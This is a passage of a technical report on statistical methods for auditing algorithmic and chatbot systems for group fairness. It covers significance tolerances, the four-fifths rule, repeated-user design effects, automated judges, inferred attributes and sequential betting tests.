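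The conclusion about the 1-point tolerance is too strong. The theory assumes negligible error in the reference value, but the reference here is the reoffending rate for high-scoring white defendants, which is estimated from a smaller sample than the rate for black defendants. In ProPublica's published counts, 1,369 of 2,174 high-scoring black defendants reoffended, as did 505 of 854 high-scoring white defendants. Treating the white rate as exactly known reproduces the bound of 2.51 points. Allowing for its sampling error lowers the bound to 1.3 points at the 90% level and 0.6 at the 95% level, so the audit does not establish a violation of the 1-point tolerance at the 95% level.

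### A test that adapts to group size

Fixed thresholds also ignore sampling error, which the size-adaptive test from Ferrara and colleagues takes into account. The test compares a subgroup's rate of favourable decisions with that of everyone else. If all four combinations of group and decision have at least 30 records each, it uses a normal approximation. Otherwise it uses a Bayesian method that starts from a flat prior, simulates plausible values of the difference between the two rates given the counts, and rejects equal rates if the middle 95% of those values exclude zero.

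One audit compared a statistical test with a fixed threshold of 10 points on the COMPAS and Adult data, over 20 random training/test splits. In some small groups, the observed gap exceeded the threshold but was compatible with chance. The test also shows when a group is too small to audit. If the system refuses 90% of all people, a group needs at least 35 members, all of them refused, before the test can detect a disadvantage.

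For small groups, however, the false alarm rate is not exactly 5%. Suppose the system refuses 30% of a large population and the auditor tests a group of ten. The Bayesian test rejects independence if the system refuses six or more of the ten, or none. When independence holds, this happens in 7.6% of samples.

In large groups, the test has the same problem as FairTest's p-value, because its null hypothesis is a gap of exactly zero. In one large group in the Adult data, the gap stayed within the threshold but was statistically significant. Ferrara and colleagues count this as a violation that the threshold missed. That is right only if every non-zero gap is unacceptable. An auditor can keep the intervals but declare a violation only if the whole interval lies beyond the tolerance.

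### Who should choose the tolerance

In the COMPAS audit, the conclusion depends on whether the auditor chooses 1 point or 3, and no calculation can settle which is right. Singh and colleagues suggest that the auditor could use the disparity that existed before the system was deployed, such as that under a hospital's usual standard of care. This sets the figure before the audit starts, but it treats an existing inequality as acceptable.

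A company under audit benefits from a high tolerance, and an auditor who sets the tolerance after seeing the estimate can decide whether the company passes. A regulator, or another body that answers to the people affected, should therefore set the tolerance before the audit. It should state the tolerance as a gap in rates, which people can judge. The auditor can then convert that gap into MI separately for each group, because a single MI tolerance would allow the largest gaps for the smallest minorities.

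Someone also has to decide who carries the burden of proof. If the null hypothesis is that the gap is within the tolerance, a company with little data will usually pass. Singh and colleagues note that internal auditors might prefer to swap the hypotheses, so that the company has to show that its gap is below the tolerance. The shop could show this for any tolerance above 0.58 points, and an outside auditor could prove a violation of any tolerance below 0.36 points. For tolerances between these values, neither side has enough data to prove its case.

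### The four-fifths rule

The best-known tolerance in US practice is the four-fifths rule for hiring, from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. If a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, enforcement agencies generally treat this as evidence of adverse impact. The lender's rates of 20% and 30% have a ratio of 0.67, which would fail the rule.

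The four-fifths rule and a significance test can give conflicting results in both small and large samples. With ten applicants per group, selecting five from one and three from the other gives a ratio of 0.6, which fails the rule, but chance could easily explain the difference. With 10,000 per group, selection rates of 50% and 45% pass the rule with a ratio of 0.9, although the p-value is about 10⁻¹². *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* criticises fixed thresholds on both grounds.

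The Guidelines partly anticipate this by requiring a smaller difference to be significant in practical as well as statistical terms, so a tiny p-value from half a million records is not enough. Tramèr and colleagues omit the practical condition from their summary of the Guidelines, which says that a smaller difference may still count if it is statistically significant and a larger one may not if it isn't.

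An auditor can combine the two approaches by testing whether the true ratio is below 0.8. For the lender's 1,000 records, the p-value is about 0.05, which is borderline, even though the same data clearly reject independence.

No single MI cut-off can reproduce the rule, because the same ratio gives a different MI at different rates. With two equally sized groups, a ratio of exactly 0.8 gives an MI of 0.0003 nats for rates of 5% and 4%, 0.0023 for 30% and 24%, and 0.027 for 90% and 72%. The rule also differs from a 20-point difference in rates, which is how Ferrara and colleagues describe it. The ratio also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. Among white Californians in FairTest's example, the ratio is 0.96 for discount rates and 0.56 for high-price rates.

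The rule's legal standing weakened in 2026. On June 9, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the Guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination. The federal personnel office then removed references to the Guidelines from its own regulations, effective July 31, according to NT Lakis' *OPM removes Uniform Guidelines references from federal hiring regulations* (2026). By October, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had sent a proposal to rescind the Guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

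The repeal of the Guidelines is still only a proposal, and the opinion does not change the statute. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) notes that the opinion lacks the force of law and that employers can still face liability for practices with a disparate impact, meaning neutral rules that fall more heavily on a protected group. DLA Piper's *US federal* (2026) adds that the opinion does not block private lawsuits or state enforcement, or prohibit employers from statistically monitoring their selection tools.

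## Deployed-system logs: repeated users, changes over time and inferred attributes

The tests described so far assume that each record is independent of the others. A log of outputs usually holds many records from the same people, and both the system and its users change while the log grows. The log may also lack the protected attribute, so the auditor has to infer it from names or postcodes. For text outputs, an automated judge may supply the labels. Any of these can make a test reject independence between output and attribute even when the system satisfies it.

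### Several records per user

Suppose every user has m records and a fixed attribute, and any two outputs for the same user have correlation ρ. If one output has variance σ², the sum of a user's outputs has variance

mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² [ 1 + (m − 1)ρ ]

A test that treats the records as independent assumes a variance of mσ², but the true variance is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as large. Survey statisticians call this factor the design effect. With 20 records per user and ρ = 0.1, it is 2.9. A correlation of 0.1 is easy to overlook. In a system that approves 25% of requests overall, this correlation means that a user with one approved request has a 32.5% chance of approval on any other request.

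In a two-by-two table, G then behaves like 2.9 times a chi-squared variable. It exceeds the critical value of 3.84 whenever that variable exceeds 1.32, which happens 25% of the time. The rate depends on the number of records per user and hardly at all on the number of users:

| Records per user | False alarm rate, ρ = 0.01 | False alarm rate, ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 5.5% | 9.8% |
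| 20 | 7.2% | 25% |
| 100 | 16% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 85% |

A given design effect raises the false alarm rate more in larger tables. With five outputs and four groups, a design effect of 2.9 throughout the table raises it to 84%.

If users have different numbers of records, m in the formula becomes Σm²/Σm, which is the number of records from the same user, averaged over all records. Heavy users dominate this average. If 90% of users have 10 records and 10% have 110, the mean per user is still 20, but Σm²/Σm is 65. At ρ = 0.1, the design effect is then 7.4 and the false alarm rate is 47%.

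The inflation also requires the attribute to persist across a user's records. In general, the factor is 1 + (m − 1)ρρ_A, where ρ_A is the attribute's correlation within users. This correlation is 1 for a fixed attribute and 0 if an auditor assigns a name at random to each record.

### False alarms on Facebook's logs

Bakshy and Eckles (2013), in *Uncertainty in Online Experiments with Dependent Data*, measured false alarm rates on real logs of clicks on Facebook's adverts, search results and news feed. They ran A/A tests, which split users at random so that any difference between the halves is due to chance, and counted how often the difference was statistically significant. They made 500 comparisons per setting. For search clicks after two weeks, a test that ignored repeated users gave false alarms nearly 50% of the time. A rate of 50% means that the variance was about 8.4 times what the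 test assumed. The false alarm rate rose day by day as users added records.

The practice has since spread. *Powerful A/B-Testing Metrics and Where to Find Them* (2024) uses A/A tests to estimate the type I error of metrics at the social media company ShareChat.

The earlier check for closed-form tests, which counts rejections on shuffled copies of the data, also works here if the auditor shuffles the attribute between users rather than between individual records. However, sex or age may be related to how often people use the system, what they ask for and when. Shuffling removes those relationships, so the check can miss false alarms they cause. Bakshy and Eckles similarly warn that A/A tests validate a method only for the case where the treatment has no effect on anyone.

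### Making the user the unit of the test

The simplest remedy is to draw one record at random from each user. The records are then independent if the users are, but the test loses power. With 1,000 users, 20 records each and ρ = 0.1, the full log carries as much information as about 6,900 independent records, while the sample has only 1,000, so the smallest detectable gap is about 2.6 times as large.

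Shuffling the attribute between whole users keeps every record and keeps each user's outputs together. The permutation test's guarantee then requires users, rather than records, to be exchangeable. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) uses this method to audit two commercial voice models on test speech. One model, gpt-realtime-2, answered 93.8% of spoken questions correctly for speakers with a General American accent and 88.1% for those with a Mandarin accent. Shuffling by speaker gave a p-value below 0.001, so repeated recordings of a few unusual speakers are unlikely to explain the gap.

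User-level shuffling can raise too many false alarms when record counts differ between groups, because it tests whether the outputs and the number of records are jointly independent of the attribute. Suppose a small minority has the uneven counts from the example above, 10 or 110 records per user, while everyone else has 20. The shuffled "minorities" consist mostly of people with 20 records, so their approval rates vary less than the real minority's would by chance. With ρ = 0.1, the false alarm rate is about 22%, even if the system treats everyone alike. The auditor can avoid this by shuffling only among users with the same number of records, or by keeping an equal number of records from each user. If there are many users, the auditor can also bring the false alarm rate close to its intended level by dividing the gap by a standard error that allows for repeated users, both in the original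 data and in every shuffled copy.

Survey statisticians instead use the Rao-Scott correction, from the 1980s, which divides Pearson's chi-squared statistic by an estimate of the average design effect. If the lender's 1,000 decisions had come from 50 customers with 20 requests each and ρ = 0.1, the statistic would fall from 13.3 to 4.6 and the p-value would rise from 0.00025 to 0.03. The critical value for MI would rise from 0.0019 to about 0.0056 nats. In larger tables, the design effect can vary across the table. Dividing by the average then corrects the mean of the statistic's distribution but not its shape, so a second version also adjusts the degrees of freedom.

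For tolerance tests, where shuffling does not apply, the auditor can use a user-level bootstrap. The auditor gives each user a random weight with mean 1 and variance 1, applies it to all of that user's records, and recomputes the gap, repeating this several hundred times with new weights. The spread of the results is the standard error. In the Facebook data, this method kept false alarms to the intended 5%.

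### When records also share a vacancy or an advert

Applications for the same vacancy also resemble each other. Ignoring this similarity did little harm in Facebook's A/A tests, because two random halves of the users see much the same items. But in simulations where an item's effect differed between the two conditions, Bakshy and Eckles found that nominal 95% user-level intervals covered the true value only 87.5% of the time at moderate settings. Weighting users and items together kept the test mildly conservative. Protected groups often encounter different items, as when men and women apply for different jobs, so auditors should expect ignoring the similarity to do more harm than it did in the A/A tests.

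Guo, Toulis and Wang (2026) give a permutation test for such data in *Finite-sample Valid Permutation Inference under Multi-way Clustering*. Their model has one output for each pair of a row and a column, such as an applicant and a vacancy, and assumes the errors are exchangeable across rows and across columns. The test removes the influence of control variables from both the original and the reordered data, which gives a slightly different observed statistic for each reordering. It then compares the smallest observed statistic with all the reordered ones. Using the smallest keeps the test valid for any number of rows and columns but makes it conservative.

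They simulated 25 to 45 rows and as many columns, with 10,000 datasets per setting and a nominal level of 5%:

| Test | Lowest false alarm rate | Highest false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation of rows and columns | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| t-tests with two-way clustered standard errors | 3.0% | 14.7% |
| Wild cluster bootstrap | 4.8% | 9.5% |

The methods had broadly similar power. These small simulations can be relevant even to a log with thousands of users, because the log may have only 30 vacancies, and the smaller dimension can cause problems on its own.

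Guo and colleagues also prove that when rows and columns have their own effects, power depends on the number of clusters, not the number of pairs. The proof assumes a variable that differs from pair to pair. An applicant's sex is the same in every pair that includes that applicant, so the theorem on power doesn't apply to it, but the guarantee on false alarms still does.

Missing pairs are a bigger obstacle because the test can use only complete blocks, in which every applicant has a record for every vacancy. Most people apply for one or two jobs, so the usable blocks would mostly be single vacancies with their applicants. It is then simpler to treat each vacancy as a stratum and shuffle the attribute within it.

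### Changes over time

Suppose a chatbot's new version refuses more requests than the old one, and group 2 makes up a larger share of users by the time it arrives. Each user has one record:

| Version | Refusals in group 1 | Refusals in group 2 | Refusal rate in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 120 of 6,000 | 80 of 4,000 | 2% and 2% |
| New | 240 of 4,000 | 360 of 6,000 | 6% and 6% |
| Total | 360 of 10,000 | 440 of 10,000 | 3.6% and 4.4% |

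Neither version treats the groups differently, but the pooled records give a p-value of 0.004 because the version and the user mix both changed. If only one had changed, the pooled rates would have stayed equal.

Shuffling labels within each period removes the false signal if users within a period are exchangeable. The auditor should place period boundaries at version releases, without looking at outcomes by group, and keep the periods short enough that conditions change little within them.

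The within-period test checks only whether the system treats the groups alike at any given time. Group 2 still met more refusals over the whole log. If that happened because more of its members joined late, few people would blame the system. But if the company gave the better version to paying customers first, and one group had fewer of them, its rollout decision affected the groups differently, and the auditor should report the pooled difference as well.

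If the auditor shuffles labels separately within each month, a user who appears in several months can get different labels, the same problem that record-level shuffling causes. With one record per user per month for a year and ρ = 0.1, the false alarm rate is about 18%. Guo and colleagues apply the same reordering in every period, which allows for any trend over time. When users come and go, this requires shuffling labels among users who were active in the same periods.

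Shuffling labels within a moving window, so that each label moves by at most a week in either direction, can produce far too many false alarms (Barber and Ramdas, 2026, *Monte Carlo testing*). The permitted reorderings usually do not form a subgroup, since two moves of a week can add up to two weeks. In the paper's worst-case example, a dataset of 1,000 records produces a p-value of 0.001 about 18% of the time under the null hypothesis. Barber and Ramdas suggest drawing two shuffles with half the permitted distance and applying one after the other. The false alarm rate is then at most twice the chosen level, so an auditor who wants a rate of at most 5% can test at 2.5%.

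This remedy is of limited use for drifting logs. The proof assumes that the shuffled variable is independent of the other variable and of position in time. Shuffling the labels therefore requires a stable user mix, in which case an ordinary shuffle of independent records is already exact. Fixed periods are safer when both the system and its users change.

Barber and Ramdas also cover balanced shuffles, in which each shuffled group contains equal numbers of records from both original groups. These shuffles were known to produce far too many false alarms in some cases. The new bound limits the false alarm rate to roughly twice the significance level, plus a term that shrinks as the number of records grows. Because of that term, extremely small p-values are meaningless.

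### Automated judges

Auditors of text outputs often ask a language model to label each answer, for example as helpful or dismissive. If the label L depends only on the output and on fresh randomness, the data-processing inequality applies:

I(L;A) ≤ I(R;A)

As with merged categories and embeddings, rejecting independence based on the labels therefore means that the outputs differ between groups, even if the judge is poor, but they may not differ in the quality the label describes. For example, a judge that mistakes short sentences for rudeness will label more answers rude in whichever group receives shorter sentences.

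The inequality fails if the judge receives anything else related to the attribute, such as the user's name or the request. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2025), in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, ran into this problem at OpenAI when they used GPT-4o to look for harmful stereotypes in pairs of answers. When the prompt stated which answer had gone to which group, GPT-4o labelled nearly any difference as harmful. It often contradicted itself by doing the same after they swapped the groups. Hiding the groups solved this. An answer that greets the user by name also reveals the group, so the auditor should remove names from the outputs before judging or embedding them.

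An auditor can also check a judge directly by rerunning it with only the name changed. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) includes name-only changes in its tests of a language model that rates call-centre staff.

Even a judge that sees no names can make different errors for different groups. If it wrongly flags 5% of good answers in one language and 8% in another, two groups that use different languages will show a three-point gap without any real difference in quality. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, correct for such errors with a small set of human labels. They estimate the judge's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR), and convert a tolerated failure rate t into the rate the judge would report:

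FPR + (TPR − FPR) t

They then adjust the critical value for the uncertainty in both estimates, which keeps the false alarm rate under control. Their test concerns one overall failure rate and assumes independent records. An auditor comparing groups would have to estimate the judge's error rates separately for each group and would need enough human labels from the smallest group to do so.

### Inferred attributes

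Random errors in an inferred attribute weaken a dependence but cannot create one, again by the data-processing inequality. The danger is an inference from data that also affect the output. Suppose a lender's approvals depend partly on the area where people live, and an auditor without data on race labels everyone in the richer area as group 1 and everyone in the poorer area as group 2:

| Area | Approved in true group 1 | Approved in true group 2 | Approval rate in the area |
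|---|---|---|---|
| Richer | 108 of 400 | 41 of 100 | 29.8% |
| Poorer | 17 of 100 | 84 of 400 | 20.2% |
| Total | 125 of 500 | 125 of 500 | 25% |

The label is right for 80% of people, and the true groups have equal approval rates, but the gap measured in the audit is 9.6 points (p = 0.0005). True approval rates would rarely be exactly equal in practice, but the same mechanism can exaggerate or hide a real gap.

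Using attributes inferred from chat logs can lead to a similar mistake. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) used the open-weight model Llama-3.3-70B to infer users' characteristics from conversations with personal details removed. The model's F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1, were 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. It misattributed non-Western users more often when they did not fit Western defaults. Even the labels with higher scores are unsuitable for an audit. If the model guesses "male" because someone asks about engines, and the chatbot gives technical answers to such questions, the answers will depend on the inferred gender whatever the user's actual gender.

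Lafargue, Claeys and Loubes (2025), in *Fairness is in the details*, build known error rates into the test. In their audit of face images, a classifier was right for 97% of the people it labelled as men and 95% of those it labelled as women. They randomly flip 3% of the male labels and 5% of the female labels, rerun the test many times with new flips, and take the median result. Random flips can only weaken the association with the inferred label, so the procedure makes the test more conservative. It cannot remove a false association caused by classifier errors that are related to the output.

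The inferred attribute is the right one to test when the system itself acts on it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with a synthetic log of an AI agent's actions, in which the reasoning trace records whether the agent took a person to be female. The audit compares adverse-action rates by inferred and by true gender, then repeats the comparison by inferred gender within ten risk bands. If the agent guesses correctly 80% of the time for each of two equal-sized groups, and the guess alone causes a 10-point gap by inferred gender, the gap by true gender is only 6 points.

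The audit also counts every adverse action against a mislabelled person as harm from the wrong inference. This overstates the harm, because some of these people would have received the same decision with the correct label.

Names that an auditor assigns to test a system also create a clustering problem. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), the model gemma3 gave one white male name, Greg Baker, an average pain severity of 7.67, against 7.73 to 7.83 for all the other names, including the second white male name. A study that used only Greg Baker as its reference could have mistaken an effect of that one name for a difference between groups. The paper presents this as a hypothesis, because each average comes from 30 responses and the differences were not formally tested.

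Names are therefore clusters, like users, and collecting thousands of responses per name does not make up for having few names. If an auditor shuffles whole names between two groups of two, only six assignments exist, so a two-sided test cannot give a p-value below 1/3. With four names per group, the minimum p-value is 2/70, or 2.9%, so four per group is the smallest number that allows a rejection at the 5% level.

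### Audits of hiring and chatbot logs

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions between 2018 and 2022. The vendor pymetrics had scored every application from the applicant's performance in online games. In the pooled data, its models recommended 58.3% of white and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. But in separate tests of each position, 17.6% of the 772 positions with enough data had a ratio below 0.8 and a significant difference to the disadvantage of Black applicants. Correcting for the number of tests reduced this share to 10.6%.

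Testing by position also reduces the problem of repeated users, because a person who applies for five jobs contributes mainly to five different tests. The results for different positions are still related, because more than 500,000 people applied more than once, pymetrics reuses their game results for 330 days, and 42 of its models screen applicants for several companies. The uncertainty of the 10.6% figure is therefore larger than it would be if the 772 positions were independent. Race is self-reported, which avoids the errors of inference, but about 60% of applicants have no recorded race, and the findings may not hold for them.

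Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, audited about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies at Barcelona's public employment agency, where staff use a commercial search platform to draw up shortlists. Overall outcomes for men and women did not differ significantly, but women had a shortlisting ratio of 0.786 in the middle salary bands, with a p-value below 0.001. The gender gap in shortlisting narrowed from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, so a single figure for the whole period would misstate the gap at both the start and the end. Candidates declared their own sex, which is missing from 24% of records.

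The p-values come from chi-squared tests, or Fisher's exact test for small samples. Both assume independent records, but one candidate can appear for many vacancies, and one analyst draws up each shortlist. With a design effect of 2.9, a p-value of 0.001 would become 0.053. The Barcelona result may well remain significant after a correction, but the p-value alone cannot establish that. The shortlisting ratio of 0.295 for non-binary candidates is less reliable because it comes from a sample of 285, and if these are records, the number of people could be much smaller.

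Eloundou and colleagues replayed the first messages of real ChatGPT conversations and changed only the stored user name. Running all the replays on one chosen model avoids version changes. Repeated users cause no false alarms if names never affect the answer, because the auditors assign the names. Repeated users do matter if names have effects that differ between users but average out to zero.

In 100,000 replays, GPT-4o mini's answers to female names used more general, layman-friendly language than its answers to male names in 53% of pairs. If the prompts are independent, as the paper assumes, that is 19 standard errors from 50%, so chance is not a plausible explanation for this small difference. The judge's reliability is a bigger concern, because its ratings of simple language correlated only weakly with human ratings. For harmful stereotypes, the correlation was 0.86 for gender but 0.34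 for the comparison of Hispanic and white names, so a low rate in that comparison is only weak evidence that such stereotypes are rare.

Name swaps also measure something different from a test of independence on the original log. ChatGPT had the user's name in only about 15% of chats, and Eloundou and colleagues note that the method cannot detect differences between groups in writing style and topics.

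A test on the original conversations would need to link each user's records, which analyses of chat traffic do not always do. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how Claude.ai conversations may weaken users' autonomy, examines each interaction in isolation. A fairness auditor with data in that form could not shuffle whole users or estimate the design effect. A provider can link the records without revealing identities by replacing each account ID with a random code.

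No fairness audit from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured its type I error on production logs. Facebook's A/A tests from 2013 are the closest substitute, but they compared clicks between randomly formed groups.

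## Repeated checks, several attributes and many subgroups

A 5% test limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% only if the auditor runs it once. With 20 independent 5% tests of a fair system, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Auditors tend to run many tests because the log keeps growing, the law protects several attributes, and every combination of attributes defines another subgroup.

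### Checking one growing log

*Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) gives false alarm rates for researchers who test accumulating data at the 5% level at equal intervals and stop at the first significant result. The figures are for a normally distributed response in two groups, but Pocock reports broadly similar results for other responses. The middle column below shows false alarm rates for tests on separate data.

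| Number of 5% tests | Separate data each time | One growing dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 10% | 8% |
| 5 | 23% | 14% |
| 10 | 40% | 19% |
| 20 | 64% | 25% |
| 100 | 99% | 37% |
| 1,000 | above 99.9% | 53% |

The false alarm rate rises more slowly for a growing dataset because each check reuses the earlier records, but it still approaches 100% as the checks continue. An auditor who checks a log every week for a year has about a 32% chance of at least one false alarm.

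Permutation tests have the same problem, since their guarantee covers one test at one sample size. In *Sequential Kernelized Independence Testing*, Podkopaev, Blöbaum and colleagues (2022) ran a permutation test with HSIC on independent variables at 12 sample sizes from 50 to 600. When they used fresh data for each test, the false alarm rate of each test stayed within its significance level. When they added records to the same dataset and tested again, the share of datasets with at least one false alarm rose above that level.

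If the auditor fixes the number of checks in advance, a stricter level for each check solves the problem. For an overall level of 5%, Pocock's levels are 1.58% for each of five checks, 1.06% for each of ten and 0.75% for each of 20. In his example of a lymphoma trial with five planned analyses, the last analysis gave a p-value between 1.58% and 5%, so the difference was not significant. If the number of checks is unlimited, the auditor can test at half the overall level the first time, a quarter the second time, and so on. These levels add up to at most the overall level, but with an overall level of 5%, the tenth check is at about 0.005%, which requires more than 20,000 shuffles.

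### Testing by betting

A sequential test controls the probability of ever raising a false alarm, however often the auditor checks the results. In one common design, the auditor starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets on the system's next outputs. The bets are fair if the null hypothesis is true, so the wealth cannot grow on average. The auditor rejects the null hypothesis when the wealth reaches 1 divided by the significance level, which is 20 for a 5% test.

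Ville's inequality, from 1939, limits the test's false alarm rate to 1/20. Suppose the auditor stops betting as soon as the wealth reaches 20, which happens with probability p under the null hypothesis. Wealth is never negative, so its average is at least 20p. Fair bets keep the average at 1 or below, so p is at most 1/20.

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, apply this to group fairness. Each round compares one output Y₁ from group 1 with one output Y₂ from group 2, both between 0 and 1, and updates the wealth W:

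W(t) = W(t−1) × [ 1 + λ(t) (Y₁ − Y₂) ]

The auditor must choose the stake λ(t) before seeing the two outputs. For the lender, let Y be 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, and let the stake be 0.25 throughout:

| Round | Group 1 applicant | Group 2 applicant | Multiplier | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approved | Refused | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 | Refused | Refused | 1 | 1.25 |
| 3 | Refused | Approved | 0.75 | 0.94 |
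| 4 | Approved | Refused | 1.25 | 1.17 |
| 5 | Approved | Refused | 1.25 | 1.46 |

If both groups have an approval rate of 25%, the multipliers 1.25 and 0.75 are equally likely and the average multiplier is 1. If the rates are 30% and 20%, the probability of a gain is 24% and that of a loss is 14%. The logarithm of the wealth then grows by an average of 0.24 ln 1.25 + 0.14 ln 0.75 ≈ 0.0133 per round. The logarithm has to reach ln 20, or about 3.0, which takes roughly 230 rounds on average, or 460 applicants.

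This bet assumes that the auditor knows which group the lender favours. An auditor who doesn't know can put half the wealth on each direction, which raises the average to about 570 applicants. In this example, a stake above about 0.5 would make the wealth shrink towards zero in the long run, even though the lender favours group 1. Chugg and colleagues therefore start with a stake of zero and adjust it after each round based on earlier results. They prove that the average number of rounds is at most of order (1/d²) ln(1/(d² × level)) for a gap of d, so halving the gap multiplies this bound by a little over four.

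In experiments on credit, census and health insurance data, permutation tests repeated after every batch without correction sometimes rejected sooner than betting, but only at false alarm rates above 50%. With the halving significance levels described above, the permutation tests were valid but slower than betting.

Betting also works under some changes over time, because the null hypothesis requires the groups' rates to be equal within each round but lets them change between rounds. In the earlier chatbot example, pooling the records gave a false signal, but pairing users from the same day would not. The auditor has to pair records from the same period, because queuing unmatched records from the larger group for later pairing would bring the problem back.

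Repeated users are still a problem, because the bets on a user are no longer fair if that user's earlier refusals predict later ones. The auditor can avoid this by giving each user one round and betting on the average of that user's outputs.

### Sequential tests of independence

To test independence for scores or text, Podkopaev and colleagues bet on pairs of records. They take two records, (r₁, a₁) and (r₂, a₂), and swap the attributes to get (r₁, a₂) and (r₂, a₁). If R and A are independent, the swapped pair has the same distribution as the original. A function g, learned from earlier records only, gives high values to combinations that occur more often than independence predicts. The payoff is

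½ [ g(r₁,a₁) + g(r₂,a₂) − g(r₁,a₂) − g(r₂,a₁) ]

Its average is zero under independence, so the 1/level rule applies again. The bets use pairs because bets on one record at a time have no power against dependence, a result that *Testing exchangeability by pairwise betting* (2023) attributes to Henzi and Law. *A Rank-Based Sequential Test of Independence* (2023) avoids this limitation by using ranks. One version divides the ranks into a d × d grid and bets on (d − 1)² ways of splitting the cells into two sets. *Sequential Predictive Two-Sample and Independence Testing* (2023) bets with the predictions of a trained model instead of a kernel.

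In simulations with 200 runs per setting and up to 20,000 records, Podkopaev and colleagues' test kept the false alarm rate within its set level and stopped earlier when the dependence was stronger. The test does not require shuffling the data. Its false alarm guarantee still holds if the distribution of either the output or the attribute changes from one record to the next, but not if both change at once.

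Comparing records in pairs is inefficient for auditing small minorities, because swapping the attributes of two people in the same group changes nothing and the payoff is zero. If a group makes up 1% of the records, this happens in 98% of random pairs. Larger batches reduce the problem, but the auditor can then stop only at the end of a batch. When Podkopaev and colleagues fixed the sample at 500 records, the ordinary permutation test had more power. The ordinary test is therefore the better choice for an auditor who has a finished log and needs only one verdict.

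### Audits with a limited number of queries

Sequential tests are also attractive when each query costs money. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) audited income classifiers with at most 4,000 queries and a tolerance of 5 percentage points for the gap between men and women. After each query, they compared how well the data fit a gap above the tolerance and a gap within it, then declared a violation, declared compliance or continued. Some audits used only decisions, some used scores, and some used logits, the unbounded values that the model converts into scores.

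The table gives the average number of queries for one neural network on two datasets, the American Community Survey (ACS) and Adult. The equal opportunity rows cover only people whose true label is positive.

| Data and criterion | True gap | Decisions | Scores | Logits | Results of 20 decision-only audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACS, parity | 9.2 points | 2,349 | 2,157 | 708 | 15 violation, 5 inconclusive |
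| Adult, parity | 17.2 points | 191 | 94 | 77 | 20 violation |
| ACS, equal opportunity | 2.0 points | 2,711 | 1,060 | 3,329 | 14 compliant, 6 inconclusive |
| Adult, equal opportunity | 7.5 points | 2,751 | 2,757 | 2,512 | 4 violation, 16 inconclusive |

Audits need few queries when the gap is large, but often use the whole query budget when it is near the tolerance. The gains from using scores or logits are harder to interpret because those audits compare average scores or logits, each with its own tolerance. A system can approve groups at equal rates but give them unequal average scores.

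Pitsiorlas and colleagues state that their thresholds give no exact guarantee on error rates. The threshold for a violation comes from Wald's classical test, which compares two fully specified hypotheses. The audit instead uses the rates that best fit the data so far, so it chooses the rates from the same data it tests. If the gap equalled the tolerance, a single check on a large sample would exceed the threshold in 0.9% of audits. An audit that checks after each of 4,000 queries has many more chances to exceed it.

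The experiments provide little evidence of how often this happens. Both networks in the sequential audits violated parity on both datasets, so the parity audits could not produce a false alarm. False alarms were possible only in the equal opportunity audits on ACS, which produced none in 20 runs for the network in the table and two in 20 for another, whose true gap was just 0.9 points. Two in 20 is compatible with a false alarm rate between 1% and 32%.

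On the Adult dataset, the fixed-sample method was always right about equal opportunity because its sample contained all 3,362 eligible records, the same ones that defined the right answer. Its accuracy should therefore be compared cautiously with that of the sequential audit, which reached the right verdict in 20% of runs.

### Several attributes at once

An auditor with data on sex, ethnicity and age can test each attribute separately, but this adds tests and can miss disparities that affect only a combination of attributes. A single test of all the attributes avoids both problems if it uses the right null hypothesis. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* distinguishes two:

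- the output is independent of the attributes taken together
- the output and all the attributes are mutually independent, which also requires the attributes to be independent of one another.

For two attributes, entropies show the difference. The MI-type measure of mutual dependence is

H(R) + H(A₁) + H(A₂) − H(R,A₁,A₂) = I(R;(A₁,A₂)) + I(A₁;A₂)

The last term does not depend on the system. Suppose half the people are women, and 60% of women but 40% of men are over 40. Then I(A₁;A₂) is 0.020 nats, which adds about 40 to the G statistic on 1,000 records. For yes-or-no decisions, the test of mutual independence has four degrees of freedom and a 5% critical value of 9.5, so it would reject independence almost every time, even if the system decided by tossing a coin.

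The hypothesis being tested depends on how the auditor shuffles the data. Moving each person's sex and age together to another person's output preserves the relationship between sex and age and breaks only their link with the output. Shuffling sex and age separately also breaks the relationship between them, so the test is then of whether sex, age and output are all mutually independent. If the only dependence is between sex and age, rejecting that hypothesis is correct, but it is a false alarm about the system.

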